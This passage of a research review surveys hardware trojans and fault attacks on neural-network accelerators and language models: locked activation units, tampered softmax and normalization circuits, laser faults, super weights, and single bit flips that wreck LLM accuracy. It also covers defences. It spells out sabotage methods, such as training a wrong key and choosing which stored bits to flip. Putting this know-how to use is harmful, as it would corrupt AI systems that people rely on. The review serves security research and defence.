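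In the lock that Xu and colleagues simulated, a wrong key adds a large error whenever the neuron's value falls within a narrow range set by the key. The attacker looks for a range that images of the chosen class often reach and other images seldom do. They find it by training the key as if it were a weight, while the real weights stay fixed. They need sample images of the chosen class, a working chip whose internal values they can read through its test interface, and the circuit description, which a foundry can recover from the layout files. They do not need to know the weights. The foundry then makes extra chips, loads them with the wrong key and sells them on the gray market.

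Xu and colleagues tested a small network on MNIST digits and two larger ones, ResNet18 and ResNeXt29, on CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows the results for two chosen classes in each network.

| Network | Chosen class | Loss in that class | Largest loss in another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Digit 1 | 37.4 points | 22.0 points |
| Small network | Digit 6 | 41.9 points | 7.4 points |
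| ResNet18 | Automobiles | 50.6 points | 7.5 points |
| ResNet18 | Frogs | 65.0 points | 4.9 points |
| ResNeXt29 | Automobiles | 69.5 points | 5.0 points |
| ResNeXt29 | Frogs | 78.6 points | 5.9 points |

The damage to other classes was mostly small, averaging 1.7 points in ResNeXt29, and tended to affect classes similar to the chosen one. When the chosen class was automobiles, trucks were the next most affected class in both networks, probably because a neuron that responds to automobiles also responds to trucks.

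The key was much less effective when the attacker wanted a specific wrong label. In ResNet18, it raised the share of images that received that label by an average of 1.15 percentage points. In the best case the share rose from 5.6% to 8.3%, and in the worst it fell from 6.0% to 5.9%. Xu and colleagues explain that the key controls when the error occurs but not how large it is.

This trojan adds no circuitry to the locked design. But a buyer who tests ResNeXt29 on labeled images would see its overall accuracy fall by 8 or 9 points, and counting errors by class would show which classes were affected. The attack also requires a lock that corrupts a range of values wide enough for most images of a class to fall into it. Under the 1-in-2ᵏ rule, a 32-bit key corrupts one value in 4.3 billion, which hardly any image would reach.

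Xu and colleagues had up to five neurons share one locked circuit. This made no difference in ResNeXt29 but increased the damage to other classes in the small network. Each activation-function unit in a systolic array serves many more than five neurons, so the effect of a wrong key there remains an open question.

### Tables and straight lines

A trojan that alters the function itself produces errors that depend on how the chip computes that function, whereas a lock adds its error at whatever value the key selects.

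ReLU only checks the sign of a number. The other functions are curves, which designers usually approximate to save area. The simplest method is a lookup table, a small memory that stores the output for every possible input. With 8-bit inputs, the table has 256 entries. If an attacker changes one entry, the function is wrong for one input value, and a tester can find the error by trying all 256, unless a trigger keeps the change inactive during the test.

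Because sigmoid(−x) = 1 − sigmoid(x), a designer can store only the half of the function for positive inputs and subtract the result from 1 when the input is negative. The input's sign then controls whether the unit subtracts. If a trojan inverts that signal, the unit returns 1 − y instead of the correct output y. An output of 0.98 becomes 0.02, while an output of 0.5 stays the same.

A table for 16-bit inputs would need 65,536 entries, so designers often divide the curve into segments and replace each with a straight line. The unit finds the segment that contains the input, looks up its slope and constant, and computes the output with one multiplication and one addition.

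GELU is x × Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is less than x. Suppose a unit divides the range from −4 to 4 into 16 segments and approximates GELU with a straight line in each. Between 1 and 1.5, the line is about 1.117x − 0.276. For an input of 1.2, this gives 1.064, close to the correct value of 1.062. If a trojan clears the bit worth 1 in the stored slope, the slope becomes 0.117 and the output becomes −0.136. The unit still works correctly for inputs in the other 15 segments.

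The damage depends on how often inputs fall into the altered segment. If inputs follow a standard bell curve, 9.2% lie between 1 and 1.5, but only about one in 5,000 lies between 3.5 and 4. A language model might evaluate GELU 16,384 times per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). If all the units share one table, an altered segment from 1 to 1.5 is used about 1,500 times per layer for each token, and one from 3.5 to 4 about three times. Each error is larger in the higher segment, though, because clearing that bit changes the output by the value of the input, which is at least 3.5 there.

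A GELU unit can pass inputs above 4 through unchanged. Normally distributed inputs almost never go far above 4, but language models also produce massive activations, a few values far larger than the rest, that do.

### Softmax

For a list of scores s₁, s₂, …, the outputs of softmax are

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A softmax circuit has to compute an exponential for each score, add the exponentials up and divide each one by the sum. A poster by PULP Platform, an open-source chip project, presents SoftEx, a softmax accelerator for BF16 numbers. It also describes a shortcut for the exponential that uses the floating-point format. Since exp(x) = 2^(1.4427x), the circuit multiplies x by 1.4427 and puts the integer part of the result into the exponent field and the rest into the fraction field. For x = 2, the product is 2.885, so the exponent field becomes 127 + 2 = 129 and the fraction 0.885, which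 represents 4 × 1.885 = 7.54. The correct value is 7.39. Designers can reduce this error with a polynomial, but the polynomial is accurate only over a limited range.

In such a circuit, an error of 1 in the integer part doubles or halves the exponential, and an error of 3 changes it by a factor of 8. The table compares the effects of such errors and of an error in the denominator on the scores 2, 1 and 0. The last column uses the three results as weights for 10, −4 and 2.

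| | First | Second | Third | Sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1 | 5.85 |
| Denominator 2 times too large | 0.333 | 0.122 | 0.045 | 0.5 | 2.93 |
| Second exponential 8 times too large | 0.245 | 0.722 | 0.033 | 1 | −0.37 |

An error in the softmax denominator scales all the outputs by the same factor and so preserves their order, but an error in a single exponential can change it. Multiplying a class's exponential by c is the same as adding ln c to its score s, because c × exp(s) = exp(s + ln c). If the runner-up's exponential is too large by a factor of c, the runner-up overtakes the top class when ln c exceeds the margin between their scores. For example, a factor of 8 is enough to overcome a margin of 1, because ln 8 is about 2.08.

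In an image classifier, softmax usually comes last, so a wrong denominator changes the reported confidence but not the answer. Grailoo and colleagues made the confidence wrong by altering the scores. Many classifiers leave out softmax and pick the highest score.

Transformers also use softmax in every attention layer, where the sizes of its outputs matter as well as their order. Attention updates each token with a weighted average of values computed from other tokens, and softmax supplies the weights. With the wrong denominator in the table, the attention layer's output is half as large as it should be.

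A wrong denominator can do more damage in attention than a wrong exponential. If the same wrong exponential enters both the numerator and the sum, the weights still add up to one, and the average stays between the smallest and largest values, here −4 and 10. A denominator that is too small can push the result outside that range. If it is too small by a factor of 1,000, the weighted sum becomes 5,850.

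A chip could check that the softmax weights add up to one. This would catch a wrong denominator but miss a wrong exponential, because the denominator already includes that exponential and the weights still add up to one.

Most softmax circuits first subtract the highest score from all the scores so that no exponential becomes too large. An error in the subtracted number multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels out when the circuit divides by their sum. The result is practically unchanged if the number is too large by 10, but if it is too large by 100, every exponential is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which BF16 rounds to zero. The circuit then divides zero by zero and returns NaN.

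Newer attention hardware starts averaging before it has computed all the weights. *FLASH-D* (Alexandridis, Titopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) simplifies FlashAttention, which combines softmax with the matrix arithmetic so that a chip can process a long text in blocks. FlashAttention keeps a running sum of exponentials and a running weighted sum of values, and multiplies both by a correction factor whenever a new highest score appears. If the new score is higher by 1, the factor should be exp(−1), or about 0.37. A trojan that changes it to 1 makes all the earlier tokens count 2.7 times too much compared with the new one. If the trojan changes the factor for only one of the two sums, the weights also stop adding up to one.

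*Low-Cost FlashAttention with Fused Exponential and Multiplication Hardware Operators* (2025) saves hardware by merging the exponential with the multiplication that follows it. This could make a tampered exponential harder to isolate, because the circuit no longer has to produce it as a separate number that a checker could read. Neither this paper nor *FLASH-D* presents an attack.

### Normalization

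Many language models use RMS normalization, which divides a list of activations by the square root of their mean square. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

yᵢ = gᵢ × xᵢ / √a, where a is the mean of the xⱼ²

and gᵢ is a weight set in training. Take the list (1, −7, 5, 5) with all gᵢ equal to 1. The mean square is 25, so the circuit multiplies every number by 1/√25 = 0.2 and returns (0.2, −1.4, 1, 1). If a trojan changes the 0.2 to 0.4, every output doubles.

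A trojan that alters the reciprocal square root can have a large effect, because the circuit computes one per token and multiplies all the token's activations by it. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, one wrong root makes all 4,096 wrong. An error in one of the squares has much less effect. To halve the outputs, a single square would have to be too large by 12,288 times the average square.

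A normalization unit that doubles every activation distorts attention, even though the proportions between activations stay the same. Attention computes its scores by multiplying two lists, the query and the key, which both come from normalized activations. Doubling the activations of every token therefore doubles both lists and quadruples the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 8, 4 and 0, and the first attention weight rises from 0.665 to 0.982. The token then takes nearly all its information from one other token. Some models normalize queries and keys again before multiplying them, which removes this error.

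The same mistake has less effect in the last normalization before the output. There it doubles the scores of all the possible next tokens, so the most likely token stays the same. A program that always picks that token would write the same text, while one that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities would write more predictable text.

The reciprocal root itself can go wrong in a less obvious way. Circuits often look up a rough estimate y in a table and improve it with Newton's method:

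y′ = y × (1.5 − 0.5 × a × y²)

For a = 25, one round improves an estimate of 0.19 to 0.1993, so small errors in the table nearly disappear. But if the table entry is twice the correct value, 0.4 becomes 0.4 × (1.5 − 2) = −0.2, and further rounds leave it there. Because this result has the correct magnitude but the wrong sign, normalization flips the sign of every activation. If this happens for every token, the attention scores don't change, because the sign flips in the query and key cancel, but the values that attention averages all have the wrong sign.

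Image classifiers mostly use batch normalization. Its mean and variance are fixed after training, so the chip only has to multiply and add, and a trojan there resembles one in a multiply-accumulate unit.

### Laser pulses during an activation function

The clearest measurements of altered activation functions come from induced faults. In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) ran small networks on an 8-bit microcontroller and fired laser pulses at the opened chip while it computed the activation functions, which made the processor skip single instructions.

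For ReLU, the skipped instruction was a jump, and the neuron returned 0 whatever its input was. For sigmoid, the processor skipped the minus sign in

1 / (1 + exp(−x))

and returned 1 − y, the same error that an inverted sign signal would cause in a half-sized table. For tanh, it returned −y. These small networks had random weights and only 12 hidden neurons, so Breier and colleagues then simulated the faults in trained MNIST networks, choosing neurons at random in the last of four hidden layers. To change the answer for more than half of the images, they had to fault at least half of that layer's neurons with sigmoid or tanh, and at least three-quarters with ReLU. ReLU probably needed more because many of its outputs are already 0.

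Clements and Lao found that an attacker who chooses neurons carefully needs to tamper with far fewer of them. But a trojan in a shared activation-function unit could easily affect half of a layer's neurons without the attacker having to choose specific ones.

Faults in softmax never led to a wrong class in the experiment. The microcontroller either gave no output or returned invalid values, and Breier and colleagues could not work out what had happened inside. This does not show that softmax is robust, because the faults still prevented a valid result. The researchers suggest flipping an exponent bit in the score of one class instead. Flipping the right bit changes a score of 2.43 to 622.08, and softmax then gives that class practically all the probability.

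The laser experiment targeted software running on a general-purpose chip, so it shows how a wrong activation function affects a network, but not how small a hardware trojan could be or whether a tester would find it.

### Sabotaged ReLU6 and pooling elements

In *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerators*, Sun, Halak and Kazmierski of the University of Southampton compared trojans in different parts of an accelerator. They designed circuits for three compact image classifiers (MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and GhostNet) trained on German traffic signs, and simulated the effect of a trojan in one processing element at a time.

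The classifiers use ReLU6, which sets negative numbers to 0 and numbers above 6 to 6. The trojan lets the unit's output leave this range. It also makes max pooling keep the smallest of a few neighbouring activations instead of the largest, and makes the final classification element pick the class with the lowest score instead of the highest. The trojan switches the multipliers to a less precise mode.

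Each layer has separate elements for the center of the image, where the sign usually is, and for the edges. The table gives the range across the three classifiers and their datasets.

| Sabotaged element | Misclassified images |
|---|---|
| None | 4–9% |
| Multiplier in a convolutional, batch-normalization or fully connected layer | 4–14% |
| Max pooling, edge of the image | 8–12% |
| Max pooling, center | 16–35% |
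| ReLU6, edge of the image | 68–73% |
| ReLU6, center | 73–91% |
| Final classification | 100% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that ReLU6, pooling and classification elements are the most vulnerable, but the comparison is uneven because the payloads differ so much. The multiplier trojan loses only some of the later digits of the product, an error that networks tolerate well. The ReLU6 trojan removes the limit that keeps activations small, and the accelerator's 32-bit numbers allow large errors. A multiplier with an error in its highest bits would probably have ranked much higher.

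The ReLU6 result shows how much a network can depend on a cap on its activations. It also makes sense that edge elements matter nearly as much as center ones for ReLU6 but not for pooling, because a value far above 6 can dominate later sums wherever it comes from, while a minimum taken at the edge of the image is still an ordinary activation.

Sun and colleagues also designed two defences that protect only the vulnerable elements. The first adds two copies of each and takes a majority vote, so a single sabotaged element is outvoted immediately. It increased the logic on the FPGA by 6% to 10%. They put the increase for protecting every element at 99%, which is about what one extra copy of each would need, although a majority vote needs two. The second defence shares two checking elements and a spare among many elements. The checking elements repeat the work of each element in turn, and the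 spare replaces any whose result disagrees. This added 0.2% to 0.4% to the logic, and a full round of checks took 52 to 148 clock cycles.

An attacker who knew about the vote would pick an unprotected element, such as one for pooling at the edge. In that case the classifiers got 9% to 14% of the images wrong, instead of 100%. With the rotating check, they got 5% to 14% wrong.

Both defences assume that an integrator or a foundry sabotages a single element. If the supplier of the design inserted the trojan, all the copies would contain it and give the same wrong answer. A wrong key shared by all the copies would have the same effect. The rotating check can also miss brief errors. In the ShuffleNetV2 accelerator, it checks 144 ReLU6 elements, one per cycle, so it has a less than 1% chance of catching an error that lasts a single cycle, and a trojan that acts rarely could go undetected for a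 long time.

### Little evidence for transformers

Xu, Breier, Sun and their colleagues all tested image classifiers, and none measured a tampered softmax or normalization circuit in a transformer. The calculations above give the size of the first error but not how much worse the model's text becomes, because later layers may absorb or amplify the error.

*Stealthy Hardware Trojans in AI Accelerators*, a 2026 IEEE Micro article by Dharavath and colleagues, comes closest to filling this gap. It covers attacks on transformer, convolutional and systolic designs. Ahmed and colleagues cite it, along with the spiking-network trojan, as an example of severe accuracy loss at very low hardware overhead, but give no figures for the transformer.

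Heidary and Joardar's ageing attack on the sentence classifier BERT slowed multipliers but did not alter the nonlinear units. Its result is also weak evidence of how a model that generates text would behave, because each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next.

Work on defences has started. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) proposes to protect chips that run language models on local devices with reconfigurable logic, which the owner can set up after manufacture. A foundry that does not know what this logic will compute would find it harder to sabotage. But the protection relies on a secret that someone loads into the finished chip, and Xu and colleagues' attack began with such a secret.

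Researchers could measure the missing effects in software, without a chip. Xu and colleagues simulated their lock in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and a researcher could replace the exponential or the reciprocal square root in an openly available language model the same way.

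## The few numbers on which language models depend

Setting one particular weight to zero in Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, lowers its accuracy on a four-choice science test from 80.3% to 25.6%, about as good as guessing. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) measured this in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* while replicating earlier work. A trojan that corrupted only that weight's products could therefore wreck the model, but it would have to identify those products among billions of others.

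A language model splits text into tokens and represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers. Each position in the list is called a channel. In many large models, a few channels, called outlier features, contain far larger numbers than the rest. The most extreme values, which can be a thousand times the usual size and occur at only a few tokens, are called massive activations. The same tokens often act as attention sinks, which receive a large share of other tokens' attention regardless of their own meaning. A super weight is a single weight whose removal ruins the model's output.

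*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) credits Dettmers and colleagues (2022) with first identifying the extreme channels in large language models. Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024) described massive activations systematically and found them at the same tokens as attention sinks. Yu and colleagues (2024) traced these activations to super weights. Work from 2026 explains how these findings are related.

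### How an early layer creates the spike

Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta, has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from several tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's running list of numbers, called the residual stream. A large number that one layer adds therefore stays in the list until another layer subtracts it.

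Sun and colleagues tracked the largest channels through several Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward part of the second layer adds huge values to these channels at a few tokens, and the feed-forward part of the 31st layer adds nearly the same values with the opposite sign. The layers in between typically contribute 100 to 1,000 times less.

The feed-forward part can produce such large values because it multiplies two sums together. For a token's normalized list h, it computes

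z = SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h), followed by W_down z

where the three W's are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. If two large positive sums both grow tenfold, their product grows a hundredfold.

The super weight of Llama 2 7B is in W_down. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives its position as row 2533 and column 7890, so it multiplies entry 7890 of z and adds the product to channel 2533. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weight is 2. If both sums used to compute entry 7890 are 0.5, the weight adds about 0.3 to the channel. If both are 25, it adds 25 × 25 × 2 = 1,250, so making the sums 50 times larger makes the result about 4,000 times larger.

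Zagitov and colleagues note that super weights are not necessarily the largest weights in a matrix. A compressed copy of one matrix reproduced the super weight only when it kept at least 1,500 of the 4,096 components, so a copy can be close to the original overall and still lose its most important weight. They also report that pruning the whole layer makes Llama 2 7B collapse. The clearest measurements of the effect of removing individual super weights come from Mistral-7B and four other models.

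The spike appears mainly at the first token of a text. Sun and colleagues put every token in the vocabulary of seven models in first position, and more than 98% of the tokens produced a spike. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same transformation to the first token in every prompt, which moves its numbers towards the pattern that the feed-forward part amplifies. Periods and line breaks can produce spikes in a similar way, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

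### One layer, and perhaps one channel

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the first token's unusually large activations to a single layer. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's activation vector is similar to those of other tokens until layer 7. In that layer, the normalization before the feed-forward part enlarges it more than the others, and the feed-forward part then amplifies it until it is hundreds or thousands of times larger. After that, its size and direction hardly change from layer to layer or from one input to another.

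The large values often arise in a single layer, but not always. Sun and colleagues list two such layers for Qwen2.5 7B. They also trained models with simpler feed-forward parts or with attention alone, in which the large values built up gradually over several layers and stayed much smaller.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the cause further, to one input channel. In one example from Llama 3.2 1B, the first token entered the feed-forward part of the second layer with a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and less than 2 in every other channel. Massive activations in this model reach about 400. When the researchers fed in random numbers instead, moving the largest one into channel 894 again produced a spike, but moving it into channel 0 or 1742 did not.

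All six models tested have such a channel, at a different position in each. A large positive value causes the spike in three of the models, and a large negative value causes it in the other three. In Llama 2 7B, the channel acts mainly through columns 10411 and 7890 of W_down. Column 7890 also contains the super weight, which a separate line of work identified.

Mao and colleagues dispute Sun and colleagues' assumption that SiLU leaves the relevant sums nearly unchanged. They found this roughly true only in Llama 2 7B. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the cosine similarity between the values before and after SiLU was 0.23, where 1 would mean the same direction. Without assuming that SiLU changes little, they derive that if one input channel has a large enough value x, the output grows in proportion to x², and a few columns of W_down determine its shape.

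Their evidence that the channel also controls attention is weaker. For ten sentences in Llama 3.2 1B, they overwrote the channel at the first token and measured the share of attention that this token received in the next layer. The share was normally 0.89. It stayed there for every setting down to −2.5, including zero, and fell to about 0.46 only below −7.5. If the channel's large value alone created the sink, setting it to zero should have removed the sink, so either other channels contribute or a much smaller spike is enough.

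### From the spike to the attention sink

Before each attention part, the model applies RMS normalization to the token's list of channel values. Suppose the list has 4,096 channels, one with a value of 3,818 and the rest with a typical size of 1. The root mean square is then 59.7, so normalization reduces the spike to about 64 and the other channels to about 0.017. No value in a normalized list of this length can exceed 64, the square root of 4,096, before the model applies its trained scale factors.

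Real spikes occupy a few channels at once, in nearly fixed proportions. After normalization, all tokens with a spike therefore have almost the same list of values, whatever words they represent. Sun and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 2 7B, where the similarity between such tokens approaches 1 after the second layer.

A nearly constant list produces a nearly constant attention key. Each layer runs many attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and in some heads the queries match this key better than any other. The first token then receives most of the attention. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a way of switching a head off. Softmax weights must add up to one, so even when no token is relevant to a head, the weight has to go somewhere, and the first token is a harmless default.

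### Large weights that do not matter

Subramanian and colleagues tested ten models. In five, they zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had located by looking for activation spikes, and in the other five, the two largest weights they could find. The table includes two models from the second group. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

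| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy on the science test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 super weights | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 super weights | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 super weights | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 super weight | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 super weights | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
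| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 largest weights | 12.0 → 12.0 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 largest weights | 12.2 → 12.2 | 76.8% → 76.8% |

In the three models not shown, accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. Accuracy can understate the damage, however. OLMo-7B lost only 13 points although its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, because the test only requires the model to rank four fixed answers by likelihood, which a model can still do moderately well when it can no longer write coherent text.

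The paper concludes that the effect does not apply to all language models. Its data support a narrower conclusion, that size alone does not identify super weights. The largest weights in Qwen2.5 1.5B are bigger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83), yet removing them did nothing. The researchers did not look for activation spikes in these five models, and other work suggests they would have found some. Mao and colleagues found that a single column of W_down accounts for nearly all of the gating channel's effect in Llama 3.2 1B. It is still unknown whether zeroing a weight in that column would wreck the model.

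Super weights are also sensitive to changes much smaller than removal. Subramanian and colleagues retrained between 100 and 8,192 of these weights in the two OLMo models and left the rest fixed. Accuracy fell to about 25% each time, although the weights changed by only about 8% on average. In a single-run comparison, retraining 4,096 random weights in the same matrices of OLMo-1B instead raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%.

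The effect of removing an entire channel varies between models. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with LLaDA-8B, which has almost the same architecture but fills in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Removing the largest channel reduced LLaDA's accuracy on a small set of school mathematics problems from 83% to 0%, and the model answered one question by repeating "buy". Llama's accuracy fell by only 4 points.

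In LLaDA, one channel is large at every token throughout the first half of the network. In Llama, the largest channel changes from layer to layer and several are of similar size, so the remaining channels are probably enough when one is missing. An attacker therefore cannot assume that a large channel is important.

### Models without the spike

Designers can avoid most of these extreme values. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with seven billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one feature at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

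| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each part | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gated attention | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| No training on the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Gated attention, which the researchers took from Qiu and colleagues (2025), multiplies each head's output by factors that depend on the current token. The model can then switch a head off directly, without a sink. Gating removed most of the sinks and reduced the largest activation by 95%, with no loss in language quality.

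Spikes and sinks can occur separately. An extra normalization step removed most of the spike but left the sinks. Skipping the early positions in training removed most of the sinks but made the spike ten times larger. A low sink ratio therefore doesn't show that a model has moderate activations.

Shi and colleagues instead changed a model that was already trained, Qwen3-4B. They masked some of the channels that normalization amplifies most, which weakened the sinks without removing them. The model then scored slightly higher on several tests. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 53.8% to 54.3%.

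A model without spikes may tolerate hardware errors better. A bounded activation is easier to check than an unbounded one, and it leaves less room for a wrong weight to do damage. Sun and colleagues measured only how well their models predict text, so someone would still have to inject errors into both kinds of model to find out how much this helps.

### One flipped bit

Changing a weight can do as much harm as removing it. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) searched for single bits that would ruin a language model if flipped. They assumed an attacker who knows the entire model and can flip bits in memory, for example with Rowhammer. They tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on MMLU and on classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

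With BF16 weights, one flipped bit reduced accuracy to 0% on both tests in all seven models. Guessing would have scored 25% on one test and 50% on the other, so the models must have stopped giving usable answers. The flips kept each weight within the normal range of its layer, so a check for unusually large weights would miss them. They also avoid the invalid numbers that a flip in a high exponent bit tends to cause.

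These are best-case results for the attacker, because Guo and colleagues report the best of three runs, each with 100 test questions. But the flips also carry over to other tasks. Flipping a bit chosen for its effect on MMLU also reduced Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 89% to 0% on the film reviews and from 79% to 32% on the science test.

Researchers found 52 damaging bits in that model on MMLU. The model has about 128 billion bits, so a random flip would hit one of the 52 about once in 2.5 billion tries. The real odds are probably higher, because the researchers tested only 100 candidate bits at a time.

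Many of the damaging bits were in W_down of the second layer (layer 1, counting from zero), where the spike arises in other Llama models. When the researchers excluded this matrix, they still found 18 damaging bits, most of them in the first layer, so protecting only the best-known location would not be enough. The result also weakens the claim that some models have no critical weights, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is one of the five models in which zeroing the largest weights had no effect.

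With 8-bit weights, a single bit flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests. Gemma 3 12B took the most flips, five on MMLU and seven on the film reviews. When the attacker could also change the few values that remain in floating point, one flip was enough for every model.

Liu and Chen (2026) offer an explanation and a defence in *Rotated Robustness*. The error from a wrong weight grows with the activation it multiplies, so an outlier channel, whose activations are unusually large, amplifies any error in its weights. They traced several single-bit failures in OPT-125M, a small model, to one channel whose activation reached about 6 while nearby channels stayed below 0.2. A wrong weight did about 30 times as much damage there as it would have done in an ordinary channel.

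One defence mixes the channels before the multiplication and adjusts the weights to compensate. In the simplest case, this turns the pair (a, 0) into (a/√2, a/√2). Spreading a single large value over 4,096 channels would shrink it by a factor of 64. The layer's output stays the same in exact arithmetic, but no single weight is multiplied by the full outlier. With the defence in place, reproducing a failure that had taken one bit change took thousands. On an Nvidia H200, the mixing made four models 5% to 14% slower at processing a prompt and 0.5% to 10% slower at generating each new token.

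Liu and Chen designed this for errors in stored weights. It should also help when a weight register in a processing element has a stuck bit, because that error grows with the activation too. It would not reduce the effect of a trojan that changes a product or a sum by a fixed amount.

### What a trojan in the arithmetic could reach

An attacker who flips bits in memory can look up where a weight is stored, but a trojan circuit in a multiplier array cannot. If a 256 by 256 array assigns weights to elements by their indices modulo 256, the super weight of Llama 2 7B goes to row 7890 mod 256 = 210 and column 2533 mod 256 = 229. An attacker who sabotages one element without knowing the model has a 1 in 65,536 chance of picking the one that processes this weight. That element also processes 687 other weights from the same matrix, and the super weight's location changes if the compiler divides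 the matrix differently.

A circuit can recognize a number by its size, but this is of limited use in the array, which does most of its work on normalized inputs. The decisive input in Llama 3.2 1B was only 8.8. The massive values mostly pass elsewhere, such as through the accumulators below the array, the adder for the residual stream and the normalization unit. In 8-bit systems, some software also sends the outlier channels through a separate, higher-precision calculation.

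A spike would also make a poor trigger. Nearly every prompt produces one at its first token, so the trojan would activate in the buyer's first test. The attacker would still need a rarer condition, such as a counter reaching a set value, and the spike would only determine what the payload damages.

Normalization limits some of that damage. If an error doubles the spike of 3,818, the normalized value stays at 64 and the other channels, already close to zero, shrink from 0.017 to 0.008. This would have little effect on later layers until the 31st, which normally cancels the spike but would now remove only half of it. An error that creates a false spike at an ordinary token is worse. Adding 1,000 to one channel of a list whose values have a typical size of 1 shrinks the other 4,095 channels to 6% of their size after normalization, which removes most of the information about that token. This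 works in any channel, so the attacker would not need to find a super weight.

Suppressing the real spike could affect a whole text, because software usually stores the first token's keys and values and reuses them for every later token. The experiments offer only indirect and conflicting evidence of how much damage this would do. Removing super weights was disastrous in five models, while removing the largest channel lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 4 points. Neither experiment changed an activation only briefly, as a triggered trojan would.

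The spike's regularity could also help the owner. Shi and colleagues found that its size and direction stay almost the same for different inputs. Software could therefore record the expected values once and compare them with the chip's results during operation to detect a missing or distorted spike. The check would miss errors at ordinary tokens, and the owner would need access to the values between layers.

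None of the trojans from *Hu-Fu* to *FINN-Tro* targets massive activations or super weights, and most of them attack image classifiers. The article by Dharavath and colleagues covers transformers and may come closer. *HAMLOCK* shows that a small circuit can recognize unusually large activations, but it relies on altered weights to make them rare. Large activations are routine in an unaltered language model. The evidence that they matter comes from software experiments that changed weights or channels with full access to the model.

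## Random arithmetic errors injected into language models

Radiation, voltage noise and ageing occasionally flip a bit in a working chip. To find out how this affects a language model, researchers flip bits on purpose and compare the model's output with its error-free output. These fault-injection experiments measure how one wrong number inside a language model changes its text. They involve no trojans, but research on trojans has hardly studied this effect.

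### How the experiments work

Researchers first run the model without errors and save its output. Then they repeat the run with the same input and flip one or more bits at random. The output may stay the same or change without warning, or the program may crash. The comparison works best if the model always picks the most likely token, because a model that draws tokens at random can write different text even without an error.

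The studies differ in which number they change. Two approximate a faulty multiplier array by flipping bits in 32-bit sums of 8-bit products. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this throughout a model. In *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026) did it to one sum at a time. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) changed either one activation right after the chip computed it or one weight right before the chip used it.

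Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected errors into the registers that a graphics processor's instructions read. Some of those instructions calculate memory addresses and do none of the network's arithmetic. Two other studies changed only weights. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, sorted the faulty text into types, and Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested models that operate software tools.

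| Study | Models | Number changed | Flipped bits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | OPT-1.3B, Llama 2 7B | Sums of 8-bit products | Set by an error rate |
| Napolean and colleagues | OpenBioLLM 8B | One sum of 8-bit products | 1 |
| Huang and colleagues | Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B, Gemma 7B | One activation or weight | 1 |
| Chai and colleagues | GPT2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, two sizes each | Registers of a graphics processor | 1 to 8 |
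| Wen and colleagues | Reasoning and coding models with 1 to 8 billion weights | Weights | Set by an error rate |
| Rubey and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B, Granite 4.1 30B | One weight | 2 |

An error in a weight lasts for the rest of the run, while an error in an activation occurs once. A trojan could cause lasting or one-time errors, depending on how long its trigger keeps it active.

### How often an error matters

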